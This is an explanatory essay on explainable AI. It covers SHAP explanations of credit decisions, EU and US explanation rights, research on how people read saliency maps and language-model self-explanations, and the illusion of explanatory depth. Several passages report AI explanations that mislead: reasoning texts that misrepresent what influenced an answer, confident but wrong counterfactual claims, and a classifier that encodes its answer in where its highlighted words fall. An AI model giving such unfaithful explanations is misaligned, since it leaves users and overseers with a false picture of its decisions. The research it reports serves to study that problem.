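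In a case much like Ana's, a company that the study calls Organization A used Shapley values to explain credit models for financial institutions. Risk analysts checked the explanations before launch to see whether the model relied on the features a person would use. Decision-makers could also see them, and customer support staff could use them to tell people what went into a decision. The institutions did not show the explanations directly to applicants, although Organization A hoped they eventually would.

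It's not clear that applicants would benefit much from seeing them. Organization A's format turns each feature's share into a percentage of the total, ignoring minus signs when it adds up the total. Ana's missed payment would get

12 / (12 + 8 + 2) ≈ 55%

A lender could tell a rejected applicant that her missed payment accounted for 55% of the decision, and she still wouldn't know whether she would have got the loan if she had made that payment.

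Organisations gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. The explanations often disagreed with experts, sometimes because the model had learned a correlation with no causal basis. Others were impractical to produce. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow, and it often picked out highly unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explainability, and Bhatt and colleagues add that it was sometimes treated as a formality.

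These interviews took place in 2019 or earlier, and most of the organisations that described their use of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice. These organisations were probably more interested in explanation than the average company, so others may have been giving applicants even less.

Research on healthcare has had trouble reaching the intended users. Gerlings, Jensen and Shollo (2021), in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?*, followed a Nordic start-up for six months while it developed LungX, a system that scores the severity of COVID-19 from lung X-rays. They found that the development team, subject-matter experts, decision-makers and the wider audience needed different explanations. But they based this on nine interviews with seven of the company's employees. No hospital was using LungX yet, so they didn't interview the radiologists,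 intensive-care doctors or patients who would use it or be affected by it. Their findings therefore reflect how a developer thinks of these groups more than what the groups would ask for.

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied what the engineers of news recommendation systems need from explanations. It describes 22 interviews that Cools conducted at the BBC, mostly with technical staff. The BBC's policies included transparency and explainability, but its teams interpreted them differently. Such interviews help show why a written commitment may not lead to consistent explanations, but they don't measure whether more applicants receive explanations now than in 2019.

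### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

Suppose Ana's lender is in the European Union and its software refuses her without any human involvement. When a fully automated decision affects her significantly, Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually lets her give her view, contest the decision, and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR calls her a data subject because the lender processes her personal data, which is a broader use of the term than in Tomsett and colleagues' list.

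A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice makes it harder for a lender to avoid these duties by buying its scores from an outside company. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

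In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the Court turned to the content of the explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained enough. It provided nothing further, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already met its obligation.

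A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to help work out what the company still had to tell the customer. The expert said the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

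The Court of Justice took a different view of what makes information meaningful, holding that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself, and the company can't use the complexity of the process as an excuse. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

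The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. It's odd to accept a counterfactual as a description of the procedure the company actually applied, since counterfactuals aren't meant to show how a model reached its output. The suggestion makes more sense given the Court's reason for the right to an explanation, which is that people need to understand a decision before they can effectively contest it.

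The ruling requires that the person affected understand the procedure and the data used, so that they can contest the decision. It doesn't specify how to check that they have understood. Presumably a judge would read the explanation and decide whether it was clear, but Ana may not understand a letter that a judge finds clear. The ruling also doesn't specify whether an explanation has to suit her in particular or just an ordinary applicant.

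Checking whether the explanation is true is a separate problem. The Vienna court worried that a company could give false information if the customer had no way to verify it. The Court of Justice required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result it actually used, including why that result differed from the score it had sent the customer. But the Court's answer didn't give her a right to the comparison scores that the expert had recommended.

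Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more, and Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases. The Court held that a country can't make this a general rule. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The lender would no longer decide alone what to keep from Ana, and the same procedure might protect Ben's employment history. But the procedure can be slow. More than five years passed between the 2019 ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment, and the Vienna court still had to settle the case.

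A person's reason for asking can matter too. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reports a later ruling, in case C-526/24, that a company may refuse a request for personal data made only to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR.

### Three recipients in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern explanation, each for a different recipient.

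Article 13 requires the company that provides the system to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The company must also supply instructions that deployers can understand. If Ana's lender buys its model, Article 13 requires the seller to help the lender, not Ana, understand it. The instructions must state the model's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article sets no comparable measure of whether deployers can interpret the output.

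Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who oversee it while it is in use can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard that output. The word "correctly" implies that an interpretation can be wrong, so someone could write a test with right and wrong answers. The article doesn't include such a test or say how well an overseer would have to do. It takes experiments to find out whether overseers who understand a system also catch its mistakes.

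As the person affected, Ana could use Article 86 to ask the lender for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements, if the refusal significantly affected her in a way that she considered harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a refusal by a loan officer who had read the 38%. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It includes no test for whether an explanation is clear.

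It also leaves room for an answer that explains little. The lender might write that an officer had consulted a risk estimate of 38%, which was above the lender's limit. That would describe the system's role accurately but omit the missed payment. Ana could reply that the missed payment was a main element of the decision, but the article doesn't settle whether an input to the model counts as a main element.

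Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It's less clear whether the delay affects Article 86, which is in a separate chapter of the Act.

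### The reasons American lenders must give

In the United States, Ana would have the same rights whether or not the lender used AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of the principal reasons for the refusal. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just tell her that she didn't reach the required score. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

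The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and report the factors where she fell furthest short. An auditor with the lender's records could repeat this calculation, so this is the easiest of these legal standards to check. But the auditor still couldn't tell from the calculation whether Ana understood the reasons.

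Each method also supplies a foil, and the two foils can rank the reasons differently. Compared with all applicants, Ana's missed payment is the bigger factor, at 12 points to 8 for her short time in the job. If applicants who only just pass average 8 points for missed payments and 1 point for time in their job, Ana exceeds them by 4 points on the first factor and 7 on the second, so her short time in the job comes first. Both reasons would probably fit in Ana's notice, but in a model with hundreds of features, the choice of method could determine which reasons an applicant sees.

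The lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against Ana. Her notice could give "length of employment" as a reason and still comply, even if she concluded that she had stayed in her job too long.

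## How do people work out what a model does from an explanation?

Most people who read "length of employment" on Ana's notice would guess that she hadn't been in her job long enough, which the notice doesn't state. They assume that the lender's model judges borrowers roughly as they would, and they would worry about lending their own money to someone who had just changed jobs.

This habit, called belief projection, shapes a person's mental model, the picture of a system's behavior that they use to predict what it will do. Researchers can test a mental model by forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output for a given input. If Ana understood her lender's model, she could guess fairly well which of her friends it would approve.

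*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) turns belief projection into a formula for what people conclude from a saliency map. The formula assumes that, without other information, people expect a model to decide as they would, and that they compare its explanation with the one they would have given. The first assumption comes from research on how people understand each other, which suggests that we assume a stranger's preferences are like ours until we learn otherwise. Other studies have found that people treat computers as social agents and even attribute personalities to them.

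### From a first guess to a conclusion

Suppose someone looks at a photo and has to guess whether an image classifier labelled it "toaster" or "quill" (a feather pen). She would call it a toaster herself but isn't certain, so she gives "toaster" a probability of 0.7 and "quill" 0.3. These starting probabilities are her prior.

She then sees a saliency map, in which the regions that most influenced the classifier are bright. She imagines which parts of the photo she would highlight to justify "toaster" and which to justify "quill". The formula scores the overlap between the map's bright regions and each of her imagined maps, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The scores are 0.2 for toaster and 0.8 for quill.

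The next step turns each score s into a likelihood, which measures how well the map fits that label:

likelihood = λ × e^(−λ(1 − s))

The likelihood decays exponentially as the dissimilarity between the two maps, 1 − s, grows. The decay rate λ controls how much a mismatch counts against a label. Yang and colleagues took the exponential shape from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people's willingness to extend what they know about one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

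Finally, Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood. For each label, we multiply the two together, then divide by the total for both labels so that the results add up to 1. With a decay rate of 3, the calculation looks like this (the λ at the front of the formula is the same for both labels, so it cancels out):

| | Toaster | Quill |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Similarity to her own map | 0.2 | 0.8 |
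| e^(−3(1 − s)) | 0.091 | 0.549 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.064 | 0.165 |
| Belief after seeing the map | 0.28 | 0.72 |

She first favoured "toaster" but now thinks the classifier probably chose "quill". If λ were 1 instead of 3, the same map would raise her belief in "quill" to only 0.44, and she would still guess "toaster".

### The test on 89 photos

Yang and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They used 89 photos that a neural network called ResNet-50 had classified, 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. Participants saw two labels for each photo and picked the one they thought the classifier had chosen. One was always the correct label. The other was the classifier's mistake or, if it had been right, a label it tended to confuse with the correct one. A control group of 41 people saw only the photos, while an explanation group of 46 also saw saliency maps.

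The researchers ran a separate drawing experiment to find out what maps people would have produced themselves. They asked 65 people to outline the important regions for the correct label and 72 others to do the same for the alternative. They used the average drawings in place of the reader's own maps and the control group's average answers as the priors, so they only had to fit λ to the data.

The control group picked the correct label 73% of the time, although the classifier had been right on only a third of the photos. An earlier paper from the same research group, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), gives the likely reason. People are good at recognising objects in photos, so they expect a classifier to be good at it too.

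How much the maps helped depended on whether the classifier was right. The percentages below, worked out from the study's regression, are how often participants correctly guessed the classifier's label:

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong (59 photos) | 33% | 47% |
| Classifier right (30 photos) | 86% | 83% |

On the photos that the classifier got wrong, the maps helped a lot, but participants still did slightly worse than chance. The maps had weakened their mistaken expectation without giving them a reliable one. On the photos it got right, the drop of 3 points is small enough to be noise. It could also be real, because projection already worked well on those photos, so a map had little to add, and an odd-looking one could put people off the correct answer. Overall, 33 of the 89 maps made people's predictions worse.

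The maps raised accuracy by 8 points on average across all the photos, but the classifier had misclassified two-thirds of those photos. If the figures in the table held for a classifier that is right nine times out of ten, the maps would lower accuracy by about 1 point.

The formula reproduced this pattern without any information about which photos the classifier had got wrong. Across photos, the correlation between participants' predicted and actual accuracy was 0.86, where 1 would mean that the formula ranked all the photos in the right order. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers hadn't registered the analysis in advance and a formula that ignored the maps would also have achieved some correlation. People's priors alone made them much more accurate on some photos than on others.

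Better evidence comes from the ablations, which are versions of the formula with one part removed or replaced. Yang and colleagues fitted each version to 88 photos, used it to predict the answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photo. Three ablations all predicted people's answers significantly worse than the full formula:

- One used only the prior and ignored the map.
- One compared the maps pixel by pixel instead of by the overlap between their bright regions.
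- One replaced the exponential with a curve that doesn't fall steadily as the maps become less alike.

The pixel-by-pixel version came closest to the full formula, so the evidence is weakest on how people compare maps. The experiment also can't show that people imagine a map of their own. For the correct label, the drawing task asked people to outline the object. Participants may instead have checked which object was under the bright patch, which would probably have led to similar answers.

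### One map, two readers

If the theory is right, two people can look at the same faithful map and reach opposite conclusions. The map in the example multiplies each reader's odds of "quill" by about 6. The first reader started at 30% and ended at 72%. A second reader has seen the classifier get dozens of easy photos right, so he starts at only 5%. The map raises his belief to 24%, and he still guesses "toaster". He has read the map correctly, and a more faithful one might not change his mind. Telling him how often the classifier makes mistakes would probably help more.

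Readers can also differ in what they would have highlighted. A third reader shares the first reader's prior of 30%, but she has rarely seen a quill and would have outlined a different part of the photo. The map's similarity to what she would have outlined is 0.6 for toaster and 0.5 for quill. The map therefore lowers her belief in "quill" to 24%, whereas it raised the first reader's.

These differences between readers follow from the formula, but the experiment didn't test them. It used a single prior for each photo, averaged over the control group, and a single average drawing for each label. To screen out careless participants, Yang and colleagues also excluded people whose drawings were far from the average, including 95 of the 160 who drew regions for the correct label. Some of them may have been paying attention but seen the photo differently, and their readings would show whether one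 map can lead people to different conclusions.

The study is narrow in other ways too. ResNet-50 normally chooses among 1,000 labels, but participants had only two options, so any evidence against one was evidence for the other. The researchers tested one kind of saliency map and didn't recruit participants for their expertise. A radiologist looking at a scan would bring a different prior and different ideas about where to look. Yang and colleagues wrote that the theory would need further testing for explanations in tables or text. Nearly everyone can also see the correct label for a photo of a toaster, but people disagree much more about who deserves a loan, so their priors about a lender's model probably vary more.

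### Reading intentions into an explanation

Projection also affects what people think a model was trying to do. De Graaf and Malle, whom Miller cites, argued that people will expect explanations of artificial agents in the terms they use for human behaviour. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, asked what those terms are and whether existing explanations supply them. They argue that people may understand an actor, human or not, by imagining what they themselves would have done in its place. In a 1944 experiment, Heider and Simmel found that people attributed human-like behaviour even to simple moving shapes.

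Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove at 50. It then went over a bump that its sensors couldn't detect, left the road and crashed. Someone who hears this account can sort it into three parts: how the software represented the situation (the limit was 50), what caused that representation (the sign, the camera and the debris), and the bump, which contributed to the crash without affecting what the software registered.

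People tend to fill in whatever part an explanation leaves out. If the manufacturer released only a saliency map with a bright patch over the speed sign, a reader would learn that the sign mattered but not how the software interpreted it. She might suppose that the car read the sign correctly and decided to speed, as a reckless driver would. Jacovi and colleagues checked a wide range of explanation methods against their three-part scheme and found that each left out at least one part. They didn't test readers, so their analysis shows where misunderstandings could arise but not how often they do.

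On one view, an explanation succeeds if the reader's mental model holds up against further examples of the system's behaviour. When an example contradicts it, the reader can revise it and try again. Ana might conclude from the lender's notice that she had stayed in her job too long. If she then learned that the lender had approved Ben, who had been in his job for eleven years, she would have reason to drop the idea. By this standard, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the AI model, though it helps. That seems too lenient if the reader rarely sees other cases. Ana would probably see only her own, and a wrong mental model can easily fit one example.

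People can also misread an explanation that is faithful by design. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers built from two programs. The first selects words from the text, and the second makes the prediction using only those words. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the second program received nothing else. To a reader, the classifier seems to work like a person who picks out the main points and then decides.

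But the first program may already have determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but too short. The first program could classify the review from the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", selected because it leads the second program to the same classification. The reader would see a sensible reason that had little to do with the decision.

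The first program can even convey its answer through the pattern of its selections, for example by choosing words near the start of the text for one answer and near the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess classifiers' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On a set of news articles with four topics, it guessed one classifier's decisions 41% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This means an explanation can contain information in a form that readers wouldn't think to look for, though Jacovi and Goldberg note that the result doesn't prove that the classifier used the positions.

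### What training in AI changes

Since people fill gaps with what they already know, we would expect a background in AI to change how they read an explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The two groups were similar in age and education. Both watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded astronauts. The robots all made the same moves, and only their commentary differed:

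- The first robot gave a reason for each move in ordinary language.
- The second only announced the move, for example "I will move right".
- The third displayed a row of numbers without labels.

The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each available move was, so they could show which move it rated highest, but not why. Participants ranked the robots on qualities such as how understandable and intelligent they were, and explained their rankings in writing.

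Both groups ranked the first robot highest overall but differed on the other two. The AI students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its moves, but rated it more intelligent. Many of them thought they could use the numbers to debug it, even though they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. One wrote, "As an engineer, I want to fix things". Only a small minority worked out that the robot chose the move with the highest number.

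People without AI training generally preferred the robot that announced its moves. They took its statements as confirmation that it was doing what it was supposed to do, which the researchers hadn't intended. But this group had no clear preference among the three robots on intelligence, partly because some of them saw the numbers as a sign of a superior mind. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent".

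Both groups trusted the numbers more than they should have. The students assumed that the numbers described a method they could eventually work out, while some of the online recruits were impressed because they couldn't follow them. Training seems to have given the students more ways to find meaning in unexplained numbers, so the result doesn't show that technical readers just need more technical explanations. But Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions and didn't ask participants to predict what the robots would do next. The online recruits may also have differed from the students in ways other than their knowledge of AI.

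### Predicting a language model from what it writes

Language models can write explanations of their own answers, and these look much more like human reasons than a saliency map does. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes how such an explanation can mislead someone even when the answer is right. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers no, the explanation has given the user a wrong mental model of how it answers.

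Researchers can test whether an explanation helps a reader work out what a model does by having the reader predict the model's answer to a follow-up question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader predicts this answer once after seeing only the original question and answer, and again after also seeing the explanation. Any improvement is due to the explanation, provided a second look at the question wouldn't have helped by itself.

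In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without the model's explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. A gain of 2 points across 700 predictions could easily be chance, so Hong and Roth are generous in concluding that the explanations helped people anticipate the model.

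The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation can help when it states a criterion that also applies to the follow-up question. One volunteer read that school programs offer free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and inferred how GPT-4 would answer a question about whether students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations helped less when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. When the follow-up replaced an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to a wrong prediction. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer expected GPT-4 to call police officers dangerous.

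Because studies with people are slow and expensive, researchers often use other language models as the readers. Hong and Roth found that these model readers improved far more than the volunteers did, by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Results with model readers may therefore be a poor guide to what a person would understand.

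The same explanation can help one reader and hurt another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared two models' explanations before and after training, using five other models as readers. Before training, the explanations didn't help the readers predict anything. Afterwards, they helped the weaker readers but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer were often wrong. Something similar happened with the saliency maps. Readers who predicted the model poorly on their own had the most to gain, while those who already predicted it well had more to lose.

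Many newer models also write a long reasoning text before they answer, and people tend to read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the new version had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They then showed 80 people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

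In one question, a model works out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The question asks which earlier sentence in the model's reasoning led it to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model moves on to something else. Most people explaining their own reasoning would probably point to another option, which restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Deleting that restatement makes no difference, since the model can still read the number in the problem itself.

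This is a demanding test, and people who fail it may still be able to predict what a model will answer. Levy and colleagues used school arithmetic problems that the models always solved, so anyone who could do the sums could have predicted the answers. Participants who assumed that the model reasoned as they did would have predicted each answer correctly but misunderstood how the model reached it. Participants also tended to make the same mistakes. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same sentence, but that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

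Participants who had studied science or engineering scored 28%, and the others scored 30%. Those already familiar with reasoning texts did no better than those who weren't. Familiarity may teach people little because even someone who reads these texts every day never sees what the model would have written if a sentence had been missing.

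## Why do people feel they understand a model when they do not?

People may feel sure they understand a system even when their mental model of it is wrong. Psychologists have found this with everyday objects. For example, most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first rated how well they understood 48 items, including zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. By the end, they rated their understanding lower than at the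 start. Ylikoski (2009) adds in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Keil (2010) writes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people who try to explain a lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct parts.

Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It is more specific than ordinary overconfidence, because people judge fairly accurately how well they know facts, procedures and stories. For example, someone who can't remember the capital of Mongolia is usually aware of that.

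Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes. People confuse what they remember with what they can work out from an object in front of them, so a bicycle seems familiar until they have to draw one from memory. They also mistake knowing the parts for knowing the mechanism, so a driver who can name the brake lines and brake pads may feel that she knows how a car stops. People rarely know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't check their own against it. Finally, they get little practice, because they seldom have to explain a mechanism from beginning to end.

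All of this could happen to Ana when she reads the sum 20 + 12 + 8 − 2 that explains why she was refused. The numbers are on the page, so she doesn't have to remember them. The sum shows which features mattered but not how the model combines them. She doesn't know what a full account of a neural network would contain, and nobody will ask her to give one.

The word "understand" may add to the confusion. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. When a researcher asks people how well they understand a device, they may be answering the easier question of whether they can use it. A loan officer who knows that any risk above 30% means a refusal can use the lender's model well, and might sincerely say she understands it.

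### An examination on a lending model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to SHAP explanations. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part over a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers with university degrees took part alone online. Most participants in both groups had no practical knowledge of AI.

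Participants played private lenders on a website that matches lenders with borrowers. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk that a model had predicted from seven features. The model was a random forest that combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Red cells marked features that raised an applicant's predicted risk, and blue cells those that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependants took 7 percentage points off the base value of 32%. Participants could also view other loan requests or invent an applicant and see what the model predicted.

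The crowd workers first spent five minutes with the predictions and no explanations, then rated their understanding. All participants then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes and gave a rating. Next, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved in general, took a test with eight questions, and saw their score and the correct answers. They rated their understanding again after each of these three steps. Six of the test questions described an applicant and asked which of five ranges the predicted risk fell into, and the other two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk.

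| Average rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | Moderated group | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their score, the moderated group's average fell by 0.87 points and the crowd workers' by 1.11. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of 8, and the crowd workers 2.66. Someone who guessed every answer would expect to get

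6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.9

Participants got about one more question right than they would have by guessing. Their wrong answers also tended to be closer to the right range than guesses would have been, so they had learned something. But nobody took the test after seeing only the predictions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

After seeing their scores, 72% of the crowd workers and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. This change is better evidence that the first ratings were too high than the low scores, which don't prove it. Chromik and colleagues had defined a rating of 4 as understanding which features matter more than others, and someone could know that and still put an applicant in the wrong range.

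A drop like this may also come from repeating the rating, because people often give lower ratings the second time even if nothing has happened in between (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023, *Broad effects of shallow understanding*). Repetition can't explain much of the crowd workers' drop, because their average barely moved over two re-ratings and then fell by a full point when they saw their scores. It's harder to rule out for the moderated group, whose largest drop came the first time they re-rated themselves.

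### How one case suggests a false rule

Participants had to work out how the model worked in general from explanations for individual applicants. This is difficult when features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

Suppose that Ana's lender switches to a model with only two features. It predicts a 10% risk for everyone except people who have both a missed payment and a short time in their job, for whom it predicts 50%. Half of applicants have a missed payment and half have a short time in their job, independently of each other, so the average risk is 20%. Ana has both. Ben has a missed payment, but he has been in his job for eleven years. SHAP would explain their results like this:

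| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 20 | 20 |
| Missed payment | +15 | +5 |
| Time in job | +15 | −15 |
| Predicted risk | 50% | 10% |
| Predicted risk without the missed payment | 10% | 10% |

A missed payment makes a 40-point difference to Ana's risk and none to Ben's, but someone who saw only Ana's explanation might conclude that it adds 15 points to anyone's. SHAP gives Ben's missed payment 5 points because it averages the payment's effect over the orders in which the program can reveal the features. If the program reveals the missed payment first, Ben's expected risk rises from 20% to 30%. If it reveals his eleven years in the job first, his expected risk falls to 10% and the missed payment then adds nothing, so the average effect is 5 points.

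Both explanations are correct, but neither shows the rule that the model follows. A careful reader who compared them might wonder why the same missed payment counts for 15 points in one case and 5 in the other. Some of Chromik and colleagues' participants made this kind of comparison. Six of them thought aloud as they worked, and all six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. One concluded that the model rated self-employed people in rural areas as high risk, which made no sense to them. Conclusions like this could leave out another feature that mattered, such as gender. Some participants assumed that a feature's effect was always in the same direction, and called the model illogical when it wasn't.

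People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support even when the model is much simpler than a random forest. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation of two readable models, a decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability). For each kind, participants judged one statement about something the explanation showed and another about something it left out. For example, a counterfactual shows what change would reverse a decision but not how important each feature is.

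Participants found it harder to recognise what an explanation left out than what it showed. They best understood feature importance and a picture of the boundary between the model's decisions, but these also most often led them to conclusions the explanation didn't support. Counterfactuals and descriptions of the model's structure were harder to understand but misled fewer people. All the explanations were true to the models, so a lender couldn't prevent this kind of mistake by making its explanations more faithful.

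### Empty explanations and expert readers

An explanation may convince people without any content. A lender could tell Ana that "our algorithm assessed your application and found a high risk", which sounds like a reason but only restates the result. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues studied whether explanations with no useful information, which they called placebic, would lead people to trust a system when they shouldn't.

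Trusting a system is different from feeling that one understands it. A study by Chromik and colleagues provides some evidence about that feeling. Crowd workers rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation. SHAP explanations raised that rating by only 0.42, so most of their sense of understanding came from looking at applicants and predictions. After the examination, they rated their understanding lower than before the explanations. This fits Keil's remark that people routinely get "rushes" of insight when their understanding hasn't improved.

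Even data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value in a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which Chromik and colleagues summarise. They failed to use the tools effectively to find problems with the data or the model, which is what engineers mostly want explanations for. The charts seemed to encourage quick judgements instead of analysis. When Collaris and colleagues tested explanations for fraud detection in 2018, their users also didn't question whether the explanations were valid, even when the researchers provoked them to.

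Ylikoski's argument about scientists suggests why training doesn't protect people from overestimating their understanding. Participants in the original experiments could read an expert's explanation at the end and see how theirs fell short, but a scientist working on an open question has no such explanation to consult. Ylikoski adds that scientific journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, and that science students get no formal instruction in judging explanations. Engineers who read a SHAP chart similarly have no correct explanation to compare it with.

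Expertise may still reduce the illusion. Chromik and colleagues tested educated lay people, and they expect doctors or risk managers may reason very differently. An experienced risk manager might notice that the model treats dependants strangely, though she would be relying more on her knowledge of lending than of AI.

### Getting the explanation from a chatbot

Meyers and colleagues list another proposed cause of the illusion, which is that people mistake access to knowledge for knowledge. Someone with a phone may feel they know how inflation works because they could look it up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

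The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* tested this with 102 university students. They predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions, then wrote explanations and rated them. One group had first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The gap between students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the group that had used the chatbot. Those students also wrote less accurate explanations than those who received the texts directly.

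Because both groups had the same texts, the difference must have come from how the students got them. Perhaps the students who had asked a chatbot felt that the work was done and read less carefully, but the experiment doesn't show this. It had only about 34 students per group, so someone should repeat it before anyone relies on the result.

PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people using generative AI were highly confident whether or not they had answered a question correctly. Most pasted the question into the chat and accepted the output with little checking. The researchers suggested the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible reason for this confidence. A simpler possible reason is that people who don't check an answer have little basis for knowing whether it is right.

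In both studies, people used a chatbot to answer questions about other subjects, so the results may not apply to people who want to understand the chatbot itself.

### What weakens the illusion

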